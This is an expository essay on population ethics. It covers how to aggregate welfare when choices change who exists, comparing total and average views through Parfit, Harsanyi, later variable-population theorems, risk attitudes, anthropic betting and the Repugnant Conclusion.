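# Aggregating welfare when choices change who exists, in utilitarian ethics and in machine ethics

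## Welfare, utility and choices that change who exists

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices that affect who will live, how many people there will be and how good their lives will be. To compare the results of such choices, one has to combine many people's welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The obvious methods are to add the welfare up or to average it, and these can rank outcomes differently only when the number of people differs between them. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, by Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, quotes a passage in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks whether society should promote total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else, and expects the answer to make a great difference to its conclusions. Anyone who builds a machine to choose among outcomes on behalf of many people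 faces the same question.

Suppose a community must choose between conserving resources and using them up. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, calls these policies Conservation and Depletion. Under Depletion, people live slightly better for two centuries than they would have under Conservation, but then much worse for many centuries, because they have to find substitutes for the depleted resources. The choice also affects who those later people are, because it changes daily life, and so whom people marry and when they conceive. A child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have grown from a different pair of cells, and so would have been a different child. These effects spread until, after a century or two, nobody alive in the community would have existed under the other policy. Parfit asks how many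 people today could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

### Three kinds of choice

Parfit sorts choices by whether they change who will ever live and how many people there will be. A Same People Choice changes neither. For example, if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, the same child would have existed, unharmed, had the glass been buried. A Same Number Choice changes who exists but not how many. Parfit's example is a 14-year-old girl who has a baby now and gives it a bad start in life, when she could have waited several years and given a different baby a better one. A Different Number Choice changes both, as when a couple decides whether to have a third child. Depleting resources is a Different Number Choice if it alters the size of later generations, and otherwise a Same Number Choice.

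Strictly speaking, many ordinary decisions change both who will exist in the future and how many people there will be. Parfit thinks we can usually ignore this and treat such decisions as if they were Same People Choices, because nobody can predict the particular effects. The problem arises when the effects are predictable. One can object to the broken glass because it harmed somebody, but this objection is harder to make against the girl's choice, since her child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit named this the non-identity problem.

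For Same Number Choices, Parfit proposes a principle labelled Q: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q implies that it would have been better if the girl had waited, which is the verdict most people want. It does not help with the couple and their third child, because it covers only equal numbers. He also points out that several principles, including those based on the sum and the average of welfare, imply Q but conflict with one another when the numbers differ.

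### Welfare, utility functions and aggregation rules

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, written as a number. A life at 8 goes better than a life at 3. The number covers the whole life, so one bad year does not make a life bad. Nothing here depends on whether pleasure, satisfied desires or something else makes a life go well.

Zero, or the neutral level, marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life of unrelieved pain falls below it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick measured welfare by pleasure, so in *Methods of Ethics* he put zero where pleasure and pain exactly cancel. Hilary Greaves's survey *Population axiology* reports the more general convention that zero is the threshold at which life becomes worth living. Philosophers disagree about where that threshold lies among actual lives. Teruji Thomas's *Topics in Population Ethics*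 (2016) lists where to set the neutral level among the key substantive questions and leaves it open.

A utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. If a grandmother would rather hand her farm to her grandchildren than sell it and retire in comfort, her utility function assigns a higher number to handing it on, even if her own life goes worse that way. Economists often use "utility" for both welfare and this representation of preferences. Greaves avoids the word in *Optimum population size* because what a person prefers and what is good for that person can arguably differ. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, utility is not comparable between people, so the contrast between total and average utility has no definite meaning until someone names a measure that is comparable, such as happiness. Sidgwick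 held that a sum requires all pleasures and pains to be comparable in quantity, because adding up things with no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity". An average also requires a common measure, because it is the sum divided by the number of people.

An aggregation rule ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people in them. One non-utilitarian example is "the better outcome is the one whose worst-off person has more welfare." Philosophers usually call such a rule a population axiology, and economists call it a social welfare ordering. Each outcome is a whole history of the world, including everyone who ever lives in it. Greaves notes that comparing outcomes by welfare alone does not mean that other values, such as desert or shared culture, are unimportant; they are held equal for the comparison. Thomas requires the ranking to be transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y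 as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) but does not require it to cover every pair of outcomes.

A rule for aggregating welfare is separable if people whose existence and welfare are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which outcome is better. Under a separable rule, a couple deciding whether to have a child need not find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Thomas, who takes this example from Parfit, finds separability desirable but acknowledges that some egalitarians reject it because they care about inequality across the whole population.

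Calling one outcome better than another does not mean that anyone must bring it about. A rule may rank a world with one more happy child above the same world without that child, and a couple may still be free to stop at two children. Greaves explains that a moral theory can forbid certain ways of producing good results and can permit people to give their own lives some priority. She still thinks that any plausible theory must rank some outcomes as better than others, though she acknowledges that a few philosophers, including Philippa Foot, disagree. Classical utilitarianism ties what is right most closely to what is best. Sidgwick, whom the economist John Quiggin (2026) quotes in *Utilitarianism*, defines objectively right conduct as whatever will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole. For someone who accepts that definition, a wrong rule for aggregating welfare leads directly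 to wrong action.

### The sum and the average

Let an outcome contain n people with welfare levels w₁, w₂, and so on up to wₙ. Then

sum = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The total view ranks outcomes by total welfare, and the average view ranks them by average welfare. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, dividing both totals by that number to get the averages cannot change their order. If one policy leaves two people at 6 and 4, and another leaves them at 7 and 2, the totals are 10 and 9 and the averages are 5 and 4.5. The first policy is better on both views, and it would still be better if the second brought two different people into existence, because neither calculation depends on who the people are. The two views therefore agree in both Same People Choices and Same Number Choices.

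That agreement explains why utilitarians could go a long time without choosing. According to the introductory article *Population Ethics*, they all accept that one should promote the sum of well-being when the number of people is held constant. But this doesn't tell them how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Multiplying the average by any positive quantity that depends only on the population size n leaves the ranking at a given n unchanged, because every outcome of that size is multiplied by the same amount. Multiplying by n gives the sum, multiplying by 1 gives the average, and there are endless possibilities in between. Greaves makes the general point that a rule for fixed populations is compatible with a whole class of rules for variable ones. Reflecting on cases with equal numbers therefore can't pick out one member of that class.

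Three imaginary futures show the split. Future A has 10 people, all at welfare 8. Future B has the same 10 people, still at 8, plus 10 more at 3. Future C has 30 other people, all at 4.

| Future | People and welfare | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | the same 10 at 8, and 10 more at 3 | 110 | 5.5 |
| C | 30 others at 4 | 120 | 4 |

The sum ranks C first, then B, then A, and the average reverses that order. Nobody in any of the futures has a bad life, and nobody who lives in both A and B is worse off in B. The ten extra people in B add 30 units of welfare, which makes the sum higher than in A, but they live below the existing average, which makes the average lower. The sum ranks C above B because C has 10 more units overall, even though everyone in C lives at half the level of B's most fortunate people.

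Moving the zero point can change how the total view ranks populations of different sizes, but not how the average view ranks them. Suppose we had misjudged where a neutral life lies, and every level in the table should be 4 lower. Then A contains 10 people at 4, B has 10 at 4 and 10 at −1, and C has 30 at 0. The sums become 40, 30 and 0, so the total view now ranks the futures A, B, C, the reverse of before. The averages become 4, 1.5 and 0, in the same order as before. If the populations were equal in size, the shift would lower each sum by the same amount and leave the total view's ranking unchanged. A defender of the total view therefore needs to say which lives are neutral in order to compare populations of different sizes, which are the only cases where the total and average views can disagree.

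The disagreement also leads to different answers to the old economic question of how many people it is best to have alive at one time. In *Optimum population size*, Greaves assumes that average welfare is low in a tiny society that cannot support specialised work, rises as the society grows, and falls once crowding and shortages set in. The average view recommends the population size at which average welfare peaks. The total view recommends a larger population, because at that peak one more person adds their own welfare to the total and barely lowers anyone else's. The total stops rising only when the newcomer's welfare equals the combined loss to everybody else.

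In an invented example, average welfare peaks at 10 with a population of 20, and each additional person lowers everyone's welfare by 0.1. The best population is 20 on the average view, with a total welfare of 200, and 60 on the total view, where each person has a welfare of 6 and the total is 360. A sixty-first person would lower the total.

### From Hutcheson to Parfit

In 1726 the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson gave an early version of the utilitarian slogan when he wrote that the best action procures "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers", and that its virtue is in a compound ratio of the quantity of good and the number of people who enjoy it (reprinted by Liberty Fund in *Francis Hutcheson's early formulation of the principle of "the greatest Happiness"*). Hutcheson was comparing how many people an action benefits and did not ask whether to create more of them, although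 his formula resembles a sum of happiness. Sidgwick did ask, and remarked that many utilitarians had substantially overlooked the question. He answered that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* observes that this brought him close to the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth treated the size and "quality" of the population as unknowns in a single problem of maximising happiness, which he defined as the number of enjoyers times the duration times the degree of enjoyment. He deduced that people below a certain capacity for happiness should have no children, but warned that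 such abstract rules would need modifying in practice.

Scholars still disagree about whether Sidgwick made explicit what utilitarians had meant all along or changed the doctrine. Quiggin counts Sidgwick's treatment of population among the errors that set later utilitarian philosophy on the wrong course. In the version of the same essay posted on the group blog Crooked Timber, *Utilitarianism* (2026), he argues that the classical utilitarians counted the present population and the children who would actually be born, but gave no weight to hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. William Paley fits that account badly, since he argued in 1785 that a state maximises happiness by maximising its population. Economists including Knut Wicksell, Edwin Cannan and Lionel Robbins developed the theory of optimum population in the early twentieth century. Greaves finds that, unlike Sidgwick,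 these economists almost universally assumed that the aim was to maximise average welfare.

Philosophers began to work seriously on the question only in the 1960s. Simon Knutsson (2024) would date the field from Jan Narveson's 1967 article "Utilitarianism and New Generations", to which Timothy Sprigge and Hermann Vetter soon replied. Sprigge saw nothing odd in the idea that adding happy people is good, while Vetter thought it morally preferable not to have children, as far as the welfare of parents and child is concerned. Knutsson sides with Vetter and thinks the main answers had been published by the 1990s, so not everyone accepts the common description of the field as unsolved.

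*Reasons and Persons* introduced most of the subject's present vocabulary in 1984, including the three kinds of choice. Parfit was looking for a principle, which he called Theory X, that would explain why Q is true and also cover Different Number Choices. In *Postscript*, Parfit (2004) still thought it was hard to form acceptable theories of those choices. He worried that this failure might cast doubt on moral theories for the easier cases too, but saw some hope of "quarantining" it. He compared the problem to that of infinite quantities of happiness and suffering, which are also very hard to handle but do not reduce our confidence in theories that work for finite quantities.

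## Why one agent's utility function does not settle the matter

In the theory of rational choice, an agent who is unsure what will happen takes a weighted average over the possible outcomes. Several writers have tried to extend this procedure to combine the welfare of the many people in a population. When the population is fixed, their arguments support both adding and averaging welfare, so there is no need to choose between them. When the population varies, the choice depends on what one assumes about people who might never exist.

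### What expected utility theory gives a single agent

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, the agent has a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The expected value is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, must have transitive preferences, and must not treat any outcome as infinitely better than another. The fourth and most distinctive condition, independence, requires that an agent who prefers lottery L to lottery M also prefer a coin toss between L and any third lottery to a coin toss between M and that third lottery.

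Many utility functions can represent the same agent's preferences. In the theorem as *Measure of Morality* (2025) states it, the utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one may multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add any constant. Suppose a woman would most like to live in Lisbon, then Madrid, then Oslo, and is indifferent between Madrid for certain and a 70% chance of Lisbon with a 30% chance of Oslo. Utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 represent these preferences, and so do 30, 27 and 20. Her preferences determine how large the gap between Lisbon and Madrid is compared with the gap between Madrid and Oslo, but not the unit or the zero.

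This is why one can't simply add utilities across agents. Suppose the woman has to move with her brother, whose utilities are 1 for Oslo, 0.4 for Madrid and 0 for Lisbon. The sums are 1 for Lisbon, 1.1 for Madrid and 1 for Oslo, so Madrid wins. Multiplying either sibling's utilities by ten doesn't change that sibling's preferences, but it does change the result. Lisbon wins with 10 if we multiply the woman's utilities, and Oslo wins with 10 if we multiply her brother's.

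The arbitrary constant causes a further problem when the population varies. Adding 20 to each of the sister's utilities raises the sum equally for every city, as long as she exists whichever city they choose. But if the choice determines whether she will exist, the 20 is added only in outcomes that include her. Whether her existence raises the sum then depends on a constant that her preferences do not determine.

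### Are possible futures like people?

*Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a 2009 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, tries to derive the average view from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An expected-utility maximiser does not care how utility is spread over her possible futures, so a coin toss between utilities of 10 and 0 is exactly as good for her as 5 for certain. An average utilitarian judges distributions of utility across people in the same way. If we think of the agent's possible futures as a population of future selves, the two calculations look identical. The post concludes that the theorem's axioms are probably valid for a social utility function too, and that society should therefore average its members' utilities. It mentions that populations can change and that people are not all equal, but sets both problems aside.

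Commenters replied that the utilities in the theorem apply to whole worlds, including everyone in them. An agent can assign 100 to a world with one living person and −10 to a world with ten, and still maximise expected utility. She can also care about equality, as long as her preferences among gambles are consistent. One commenter asked how anyone could compare units of utility between people. Another reply was that a definition of rationality can't settle questions about population changes unless it addresses them. Otherwise it would favour one person at 11 over a million people at 10 merely because it did not account for the difference in numbers.

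These replies succeed, and the analogy fails on the choice between summing and averaging. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a probability-weighted sum over outcomes is already an average, and expected utility theory never has to choose between the two. The number of people can vary, so total and average welfare can rank worlds differently. A machine that maximises expected utility could therefore rank worlds by total welfare, average welfare, or something unrelated to welfare.

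### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Deriving a ranking for society from individual preferences requires a premise that connects them. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, and that the ranking of lotteries from society's point of view does too. It links the two with the Pareto principle, which comes in several strengths. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) defines them exactly. Under Pareto indifference, two options are equally good for society if every individual is indifferent between them. Strong Pareto adds that if everyone finds x at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y for society, and better if at least one person strictly prefers x.

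From these premises Harsanyi derived that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two people, assuming that every combination of utilities occurs in some outcome. By Pareto indifference, two outcomes that give both people the same utilities are equally good, so society's utility depends only on that pair of numbers. Write it as W(u₁, u₂). Now compare an outcome in which both people have 5 with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each person has an expected utility of 5 either way and is indifferent, so society must be indifferent too. But society also maximises expected utility, so

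W(5, 5) = ½ W(10, 0) + ½ W(0, 10)

The same argument applies to every pair of outcomes and every probability. Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies all these equations, and strong Pareto makes each weight positive.

Egalitarians object to the indifference this argument relies on. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, illustrate the objection with two people, Ann and Bob, and two possible lives, one better than the other. In the first option, a coin toss decides whether both get the good life or both get the bad one. In the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets the good life and which gets the bad one. In the third, Ann gets the good life for certain and Bob gets the bad one. If society treats Ann and Bob impartially, Harsanyi's premises make all three options equally good. But someone who dislikes unequal results may prefer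 the first to the second, and someone who cares about fair chances may prefer the second to the third.

The theorem also leaves the weights open. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version for large populations cannot guarantee equal weights, and that doing so would require giving the scale of each person's utilities a meaning of its own. In the family that has to move, the theorem allows any positive weights for the sister and the brother, so it permits any of the three cities. McCarthy and colleagues therefore distinguish the aggregation theorem, which yields a weighted sum, from what they call Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem. The utilitarian theorem also assumes that we can compare one person's welfare with another's and that society treats people impartially, and it yields an unweighted sum.

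Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that even this sum is the one utilitarians have in mind. Classical utilitarians begin with an independent idea of how well each life goes, and the utilities that represent choices among gambles may not measure that. Suppose everyone is cautious about risk, and the utility that represents each person's choices is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people welfare of 16 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. Harsanyi's sum is 4 in both cases, because √16 + √0 = √4 + √4, but total welfare is 16 in the first and 8 in the second. To treat Harsanyi's sum as total welfare, a utilitarian has to argue that expected utility measures welfare, which the theorem does not show.

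All of this requires a fixed population. Each of the same n individuals must have a utility for every outcome, and the Pareto principle compares options by their preferences. If a couple's third child exists in one outcome but not in another, the theorem does not specify a utility for the child in the outcome where it is never born. The 2019 generalisation drops completeness and continuity and allows infinitely many people, but it still requires each individual to have a ranking of the options. With n fixed, the theorem also gives no more support to the sum of utilities than to the average.

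### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953. Imagine someone who has to rank societies out of self-interest without knowing who in them they will be, with an equal chance of being each of the n members. The philosopher John Rawls later gave this device its usual name, the veil of ignorance. An observer who maximises expected utility ranks societies by

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

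The observer device makes sense only if the observer can place being Ann and being Bob on one scale. Critics including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome question its use even for fixed populations. If one accepts the device, the weights are equal. Because the population size n is the same in every society, the observer again has no reason to distinguish the sum from the average.

When n varies, the observer's expected welfare depends on whether the observer is certain to exist. In the three futures from the previous section, A has 10 people at welfare 8, B has the same people plus 10 more at 3, and C has 30 others at 4, which makes 50 possible people in total. An observer who is sure to be one of the people in each future expects that future's average welfare. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the 50 has a 40 in 50 chance of never existing in A, 30 in 50 in B and 20 in 50 in C,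 and so has to give non-existence a value.

| Observer's situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to exist | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| May not exist, valued at 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| May not exist, valued at 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4 |

With non-existence valued at 0, the observer ranks the futures by total welfare, C first. With non-existence valued at 4, the order reverses. In general, if there are N possible people and non-existence has the value c, the observer's expected welfare is

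c + (1/N) × [(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)]

Including more possible people raises N, which shrinks the differences between futures without changing their order. The order does depend on c, because each life counts only by the amount its welfare exceeds c. So c is a critical level, and the total view is the case where c is zero.

Harsanyi thought the veil led to the average view and defended this in correspondence that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published in 1983. Rawls also associated the veil with the average view. McCarthy and colleagues answer that nobody has made clear whether the people behind the veil are supposed to be certain of existing. Settling that question already amounts to choosing a rule, so the veil cannot provide an independent reason for the choice.

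### Theorems for variable populations

McCarthy and colleagues extend Harsanyi's approach by treating non-existence as one of the things that can happen to a possible person. Each person then faces a prospect, such as a 30% chance of a life at 8 and a 70% chance of never existing. They assume a ranking of these prospects and ask how a ranking for society should depend on it. Their theorem has three axioms:

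- Anteriority: if every possible person faces the same prospect under two social lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone in a group would face prospect P under one lottery and prospect Q under another, and nobody else could exist, society ranks the lotteries as the individual ranking ranks P and Q.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: exchanging people's identities in one branch of a lottery makes no difference to how good it is.

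Together these axioms allow at most one social ranking for any given ranking of prospects. That ranking compares lotteries by the prospect each would give someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a group that includes everyone who might exist. The axioms therefore imply the veil of ignorance rather than assume it. The ranking exists only if mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of never existing doesn't change which of them is better.

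The theorem's axioms permit three different views of how non-existence compares with a life. If non-existence has a utility like any other outcome, the social ranking takes the total or critical-level form. If a prospect's value for a person is its value given that the person exists, the ranking is a version of the average view. If prospects that give a person different chances of existing are incomparable, then social lotteries with different expected population sizes are incomparable too.

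The average version, however, violates independence. Someone who looks only at value given existence prefers a half chance of a life at 8 and a half chance of never existing to a certain life at 6, because the gamble is worth 8 given existence. Mixing each option, half and half, with a life at 0 turns the certain life into an even chance of 6 or 0, worth 3. It turns the gamble into a quarter chance of 8, a quarter chance of never existing and a half chance of 0, worth about 2.7 given existence. The preference has reversed, which independence rules out. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, the social ranking has an expected-total form exactly when the individual ranking satisfies independence. If one applies independence to prospects that include never existing, the LessWrong argument therefore counts against the average view. A defender of the average can refuse to apply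 it there, on the grounds that never existing is neither better nor worse for a person than any life. Many utilitarians accept that claim, but usually not as a reason to restrict independence.

When outcomes are uncertain, the average view can also be applied through several different rules. Suppose a coin toss will produce either one person with welfare 0 or that person and a second, each with welfare 12. The average welfare is 0 or 12, so its expected value is 6. Dividing expected total welfare, 12, by expected population, 1.5, gives 8. Averaging the two people's expected welfare, each calculated on the condition that the person exists, gives 9. An alternative with one person at 7 for certain is better than the gamble on the first calculation and worse on the other two. Of these three rules, only dividing expected total by expected population satisfies the axioms of McCarthy and colleagues.

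Economists have taken a route that assumes expected utility for society from the start. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson published the main result in 1998, which Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, restate. Besides social expected utility, the theorem assumes strong Pareto for outcomes with the same people, impartiality and continuity. It also assumes that some population exists to which one could add a person at some welfare level without making things better or worse. Its most controversial axiom is separability, applied only to outcomes that involve no risk. Society must then maximise the expected value of

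φ( [g(w₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)] )

Here c is a critical level, and g and φ are increasing functions. If g flattens out as welfare rises, an extra unit counts more when it goes to someone worse off. If φ flattens out, society is averse to risk about the total.

Spears and Zuber found three sets of axioms that eliminate φ, so that society maximises the expected value of the sum inside the brackets. All three keep the basic assumptions but replace separability for riskless outcomes.

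The most novel replacement axiom concerns people who may or may not exist. If we can give a certain probability of existing either to someone who would have a better life or to someone who would have a worse one, the axiom requires giving it to the person with the better life, everything else being equal. This excludes the average view, even though the axiom seems very weak. Suppose a coin toss produces one person at 10 on heads and nine people at 10 on tails. We can arrange for Ada to exist on heads with a welfare of 4, or for Ben to exist on tails with a welfare of 2. With Ada, the average is 7 on heads and 10 on tails, for an expected average of 8.5. With Ben, it is 10 on heads and 9.2 on tails, for an expected average of 9.6. A rule that maximises the expected average chooses Ben, because his low welfare reduces the average less in a larger population.

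Another set of axioms combines two conditions. First, adding a person who is certain to exist at a given welfare level under both options must not change which option is better. Second, society must be neutral about risk in population size when everyone has the same welfare, so 10 billion people are exactly as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion at the same level. The average view satisfies the second condition, since the average is the same in each case, but violates the first.

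The set of axioms closest to Harsanyi's is built on a principle that Spears and Zuber call individual dominance. The principle compares two lotteries under which the same people are certain to exist. If each person's prospect is better under one lottery, judged by how society would rank that prospect for a single person alone, then that lottery is better overall. This principle alone still allows mixtures of the average and the sum. Spears and Zuber exclude them by adding either a constant critical level or an axiom that makes the value of extra lives independent of the risks other people face.

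None of these results determines the value of c or the shape of g. The total view is the member of the family with c at zero and g a straight line, and it needs separate arguments for both. Spears and Zuber acknowledge that some readers will see their theorems as a list of drawbacks. The rules they characterise cannot incorporate aversion to risk in the number of people alone, and they do not account for how adding a person changes the degree of inequality. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches the same family without assuming expected utility theory. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, allow society's ranking to be incomplete and derive a set of critical levels instead of a single one.

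### People's own attitudes to risk

Harsanyi's arguments assume that people judge their own prospects by expected utility. Some philosophers, notably Lara Buchak, think it can be rational to be more cautious than that. In her theory, a person's risk function r converts the probability of gaining at least a certain amount into a weight. If r(p) = p², an example that McCarthy and colleagues use, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5 to the person who faces it, rather than its expected utility of 5.

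If everyone evaluates prospects in this way, the theorem of McCarthy and colleagues no longer leads to ranking outcomes by total welfare, even for a fixed population. It is better for four people to be at 1 each than at 5, 0, 1 and 1, although the total is smaller. But if the last two people are at 0 in both cases, 5, 0, 0, 0 is better than 1, 1, 0, 0. Caution about which life one might have produces something like a concern for equality, and the ranking now depends on people whom the choice does not affect.

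A rule that respects people's own attitudes to risk has to evaluate each person's prospect before adding across people. Suppose two people with the risk function above can either each have 3 for certain or toss a coin that gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. If we first add up welfare within each outcome, the toss ranks higher, because it produces a total of 10 however the coin lands, while the certain option produces 6. But each person values the toss at only 2.5 and so prefers the certain 3. Evaluating each person's prospect first and then adding gives 6 for the certain option and 5 for the toss, which matches their preferences.

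Evaluating each person's prospect first works badly when people may not exist. Suppose somebody will certainly live at welfare level 10, but chance will decide which of 100 possible people it is, as it does whenever a couple conceives a child. Each has a 1% chance of living at 10. If non-existence counts as 0, the risk function reduces that prospect to 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, and the 100 prospects add up to 0.1. This method therefore ranks one particular person who will certainly live at 1 as ten times as good.

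One might instead evaluate each prospect assuming the person exists, then multiply the result by the probability that they do. This fixes the example, but it can count preventing a life worth living as an improvement, even when doing so affects nobody else. Someone who is certain to exist, with an even chance of 10 or 1, has a prospect worth 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3.25. If they would exist only when they would get 10, the value rises to ½ × 10 = 5.

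These difficulties support the argument that no known rule both defers to people's own attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. The argument does not rule out a better rule. Adding welfare within each outcome first avoids these difficulties, but it overrides the two cautious people in the coin toss. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and dispute whether we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They see a further obstacle for future people, related to the non-identity problem.

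### A bet that depends on the aggregation rule

Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether to sum or average welfare, but that choice can determine which bets an expected-utility maximiser should accept. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an example. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one agent, and on tails it creates two identical agents in separate, identical rooms. It offers each agent a ticket that costs x pounds and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents don't know how the coin landed or whether they have a copy. Because they are identical, either all buy or none do. Each pound adds the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it.

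Agents who want to maximise the sum of welfare count the gain on tails twice, because two of them receive it. Buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x

so they pay anything up to 2/3 of a pound. Agents who want to maximise the average count the gain on tails once, since two people who each gain 1 − x have an average gain of 1 − x. For them buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and they pay at most half a pound. At a price of 60 pence, the ticket has an expected value of plus 10 pence for the sum-maximisers and minus 10 pence for the average-maximisers. Both kinds of agent are rational and have the same evidence.

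Philosophers usually treat such cases as a question about belief. Some think an agent who wakes up in one of the rooms should give tails a probability of 1/2. Others think it should be 2/3, because two of the three situations she might be in follow tails. Armstrong derives both prices using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, although they look like bets from these two camps. He imagines an agent who exists before the toss and can commit her successors to a policy. He then argues that the created agents should follow the same policy, because how they came to face the choice is irrelevant to it. An agent's bets therefore reveal her beliefs only if we also know how she values her copies.

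Motives other than altruism can also lead to either price. An agent who cares only about some cause, and will donate any winnings to it, pays up to 2/3, because the cause receives two payments on tails. A selfish agent's price depends on what she counts as herself. If she values whichever single agent exists after heads, she pays up to 1/2. If a world containing only the other agent is worth nothing to her, she pays up to 2/3.

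The average-maximiser's price also depends on who else is in the world. Suppose there are k other people whose welfare goes into the average and whom the bet does not affect. The gain on tails is now 2(1 − x)/(2 + k), and the loss on heads is x/(1 + k). Setting them equal gives a maximum price of

x = 2(1 + k) / (4 + 3k)

The most an average-maximiser would pay is 1/2 when k, the number of other people, is zero. This rises to about 0.57 when k is one and about 0.65 when k is ten, and it approaches 2/3 as k grows. The sum-maximiser would pay up to 2/3 whatever the value of k. An average-maximiser would therefore turn down the 60-pence ticket in an otherwise empty universe but buy it in one with ten bystanders.

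## The total view

On the total view, a new life adds exactly its welfare to the value of an outcome, without subtracting a critical level. Defenders of the view therefore have to argue that adding any life with welfare above zero makes an outcome better, and that the ten-billionth life adds as much as the first if its welfare is the same.

### Why add up lives?

Defenders start from impartiality, the idea that a unit of welfare has the same value whoever enjoys it, whenever they live, and whether or not they would have existed anyway. The rule is simple and needs only a welfare scale with a zero point. It ranks every pair of finite populations, because one finite sum is always greater than, less than or equal to another. It is also separable, because people who live equally well in both outcomes add the same amount to each sum and so don't affect the ranking.

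To argue that a new life can add value, Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, compares an empty world with a world of one person. It is better for that person to live at welfare 1 than at ½, and a life at ½ is at least as good as no life, so one person at 1 is better than nobody. An opponent may reply that never existing can't be compared with any life. Huemer answers that you should prefer surviving happily to dying now, even though you would have no welfare after your death. The analogy is imperfect, because someone who dies loses a future, while the empty world contains nobody who could lose one.

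Huemer also argues that the value of good lives does not shrink as their number grows. Money matters less to the rich because each extra pound buys them less welfare, but welfare can't lose its value for that reason. If we discovered that far more people had lived in the past than we thought, we would have no less reason to prevent a nuclear war. Most people also think that creating a miserable life is just as bad however many miserable people there already are. Suppose we create people in batches, each with one person at −10 and a million at 10. If the combined value of the happy lives could never exceed 100 billion, the misery would outweigh it after ten billion batches, and a population with a million happy people for every unhappy one would be bad overall.

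Another argument concerns how to trade off the number of people against their quality of life. Someone who enjoys two five-minute pleasures at once, each worth 10, has a welfare level of 20 for five minutes. According to Huemer, it would be just as good for that person to have one pleasure after the other, at a level of 10 for ten minutes, and also just as good for two people to have one pleasure each. If so, halving the average and doubling the number of people makes things no worse. The argument depends most on the last step, which treats creating a second person to enjoy a pleasure as equal in value to prolonging the first person's life.

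Many people who doubt these arguments still accept the weaker claim that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse. This is called the Mere Addition Principle. Greaves explains its appeal by asking how the added people could make things worse when they are, if anything, glad to be alive and hurt no one. The total view goes further, since it implies that every such addition is an improvement.

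### The Repugnant Conclusion

A million people at welfare 100 have a total of 100 million. A billion people at 0.1 have the same total, so adding one more person at 0.1 makes the larger population better. In general, if n people live at a high level h, any population of more than nh/ε people at a tiny positive level ε has a larger total. The total view therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population of excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Greaves notes that this depends on welfare having a structure like that of the real numbers, where enough small amounts add up to more than any large one.

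In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop. He also likens it to Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, an imagined being whose life is worth so much that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit dismisses Nozick's example because nobody can imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours. We can, however, imagine a life barely worth living, and many such lives.

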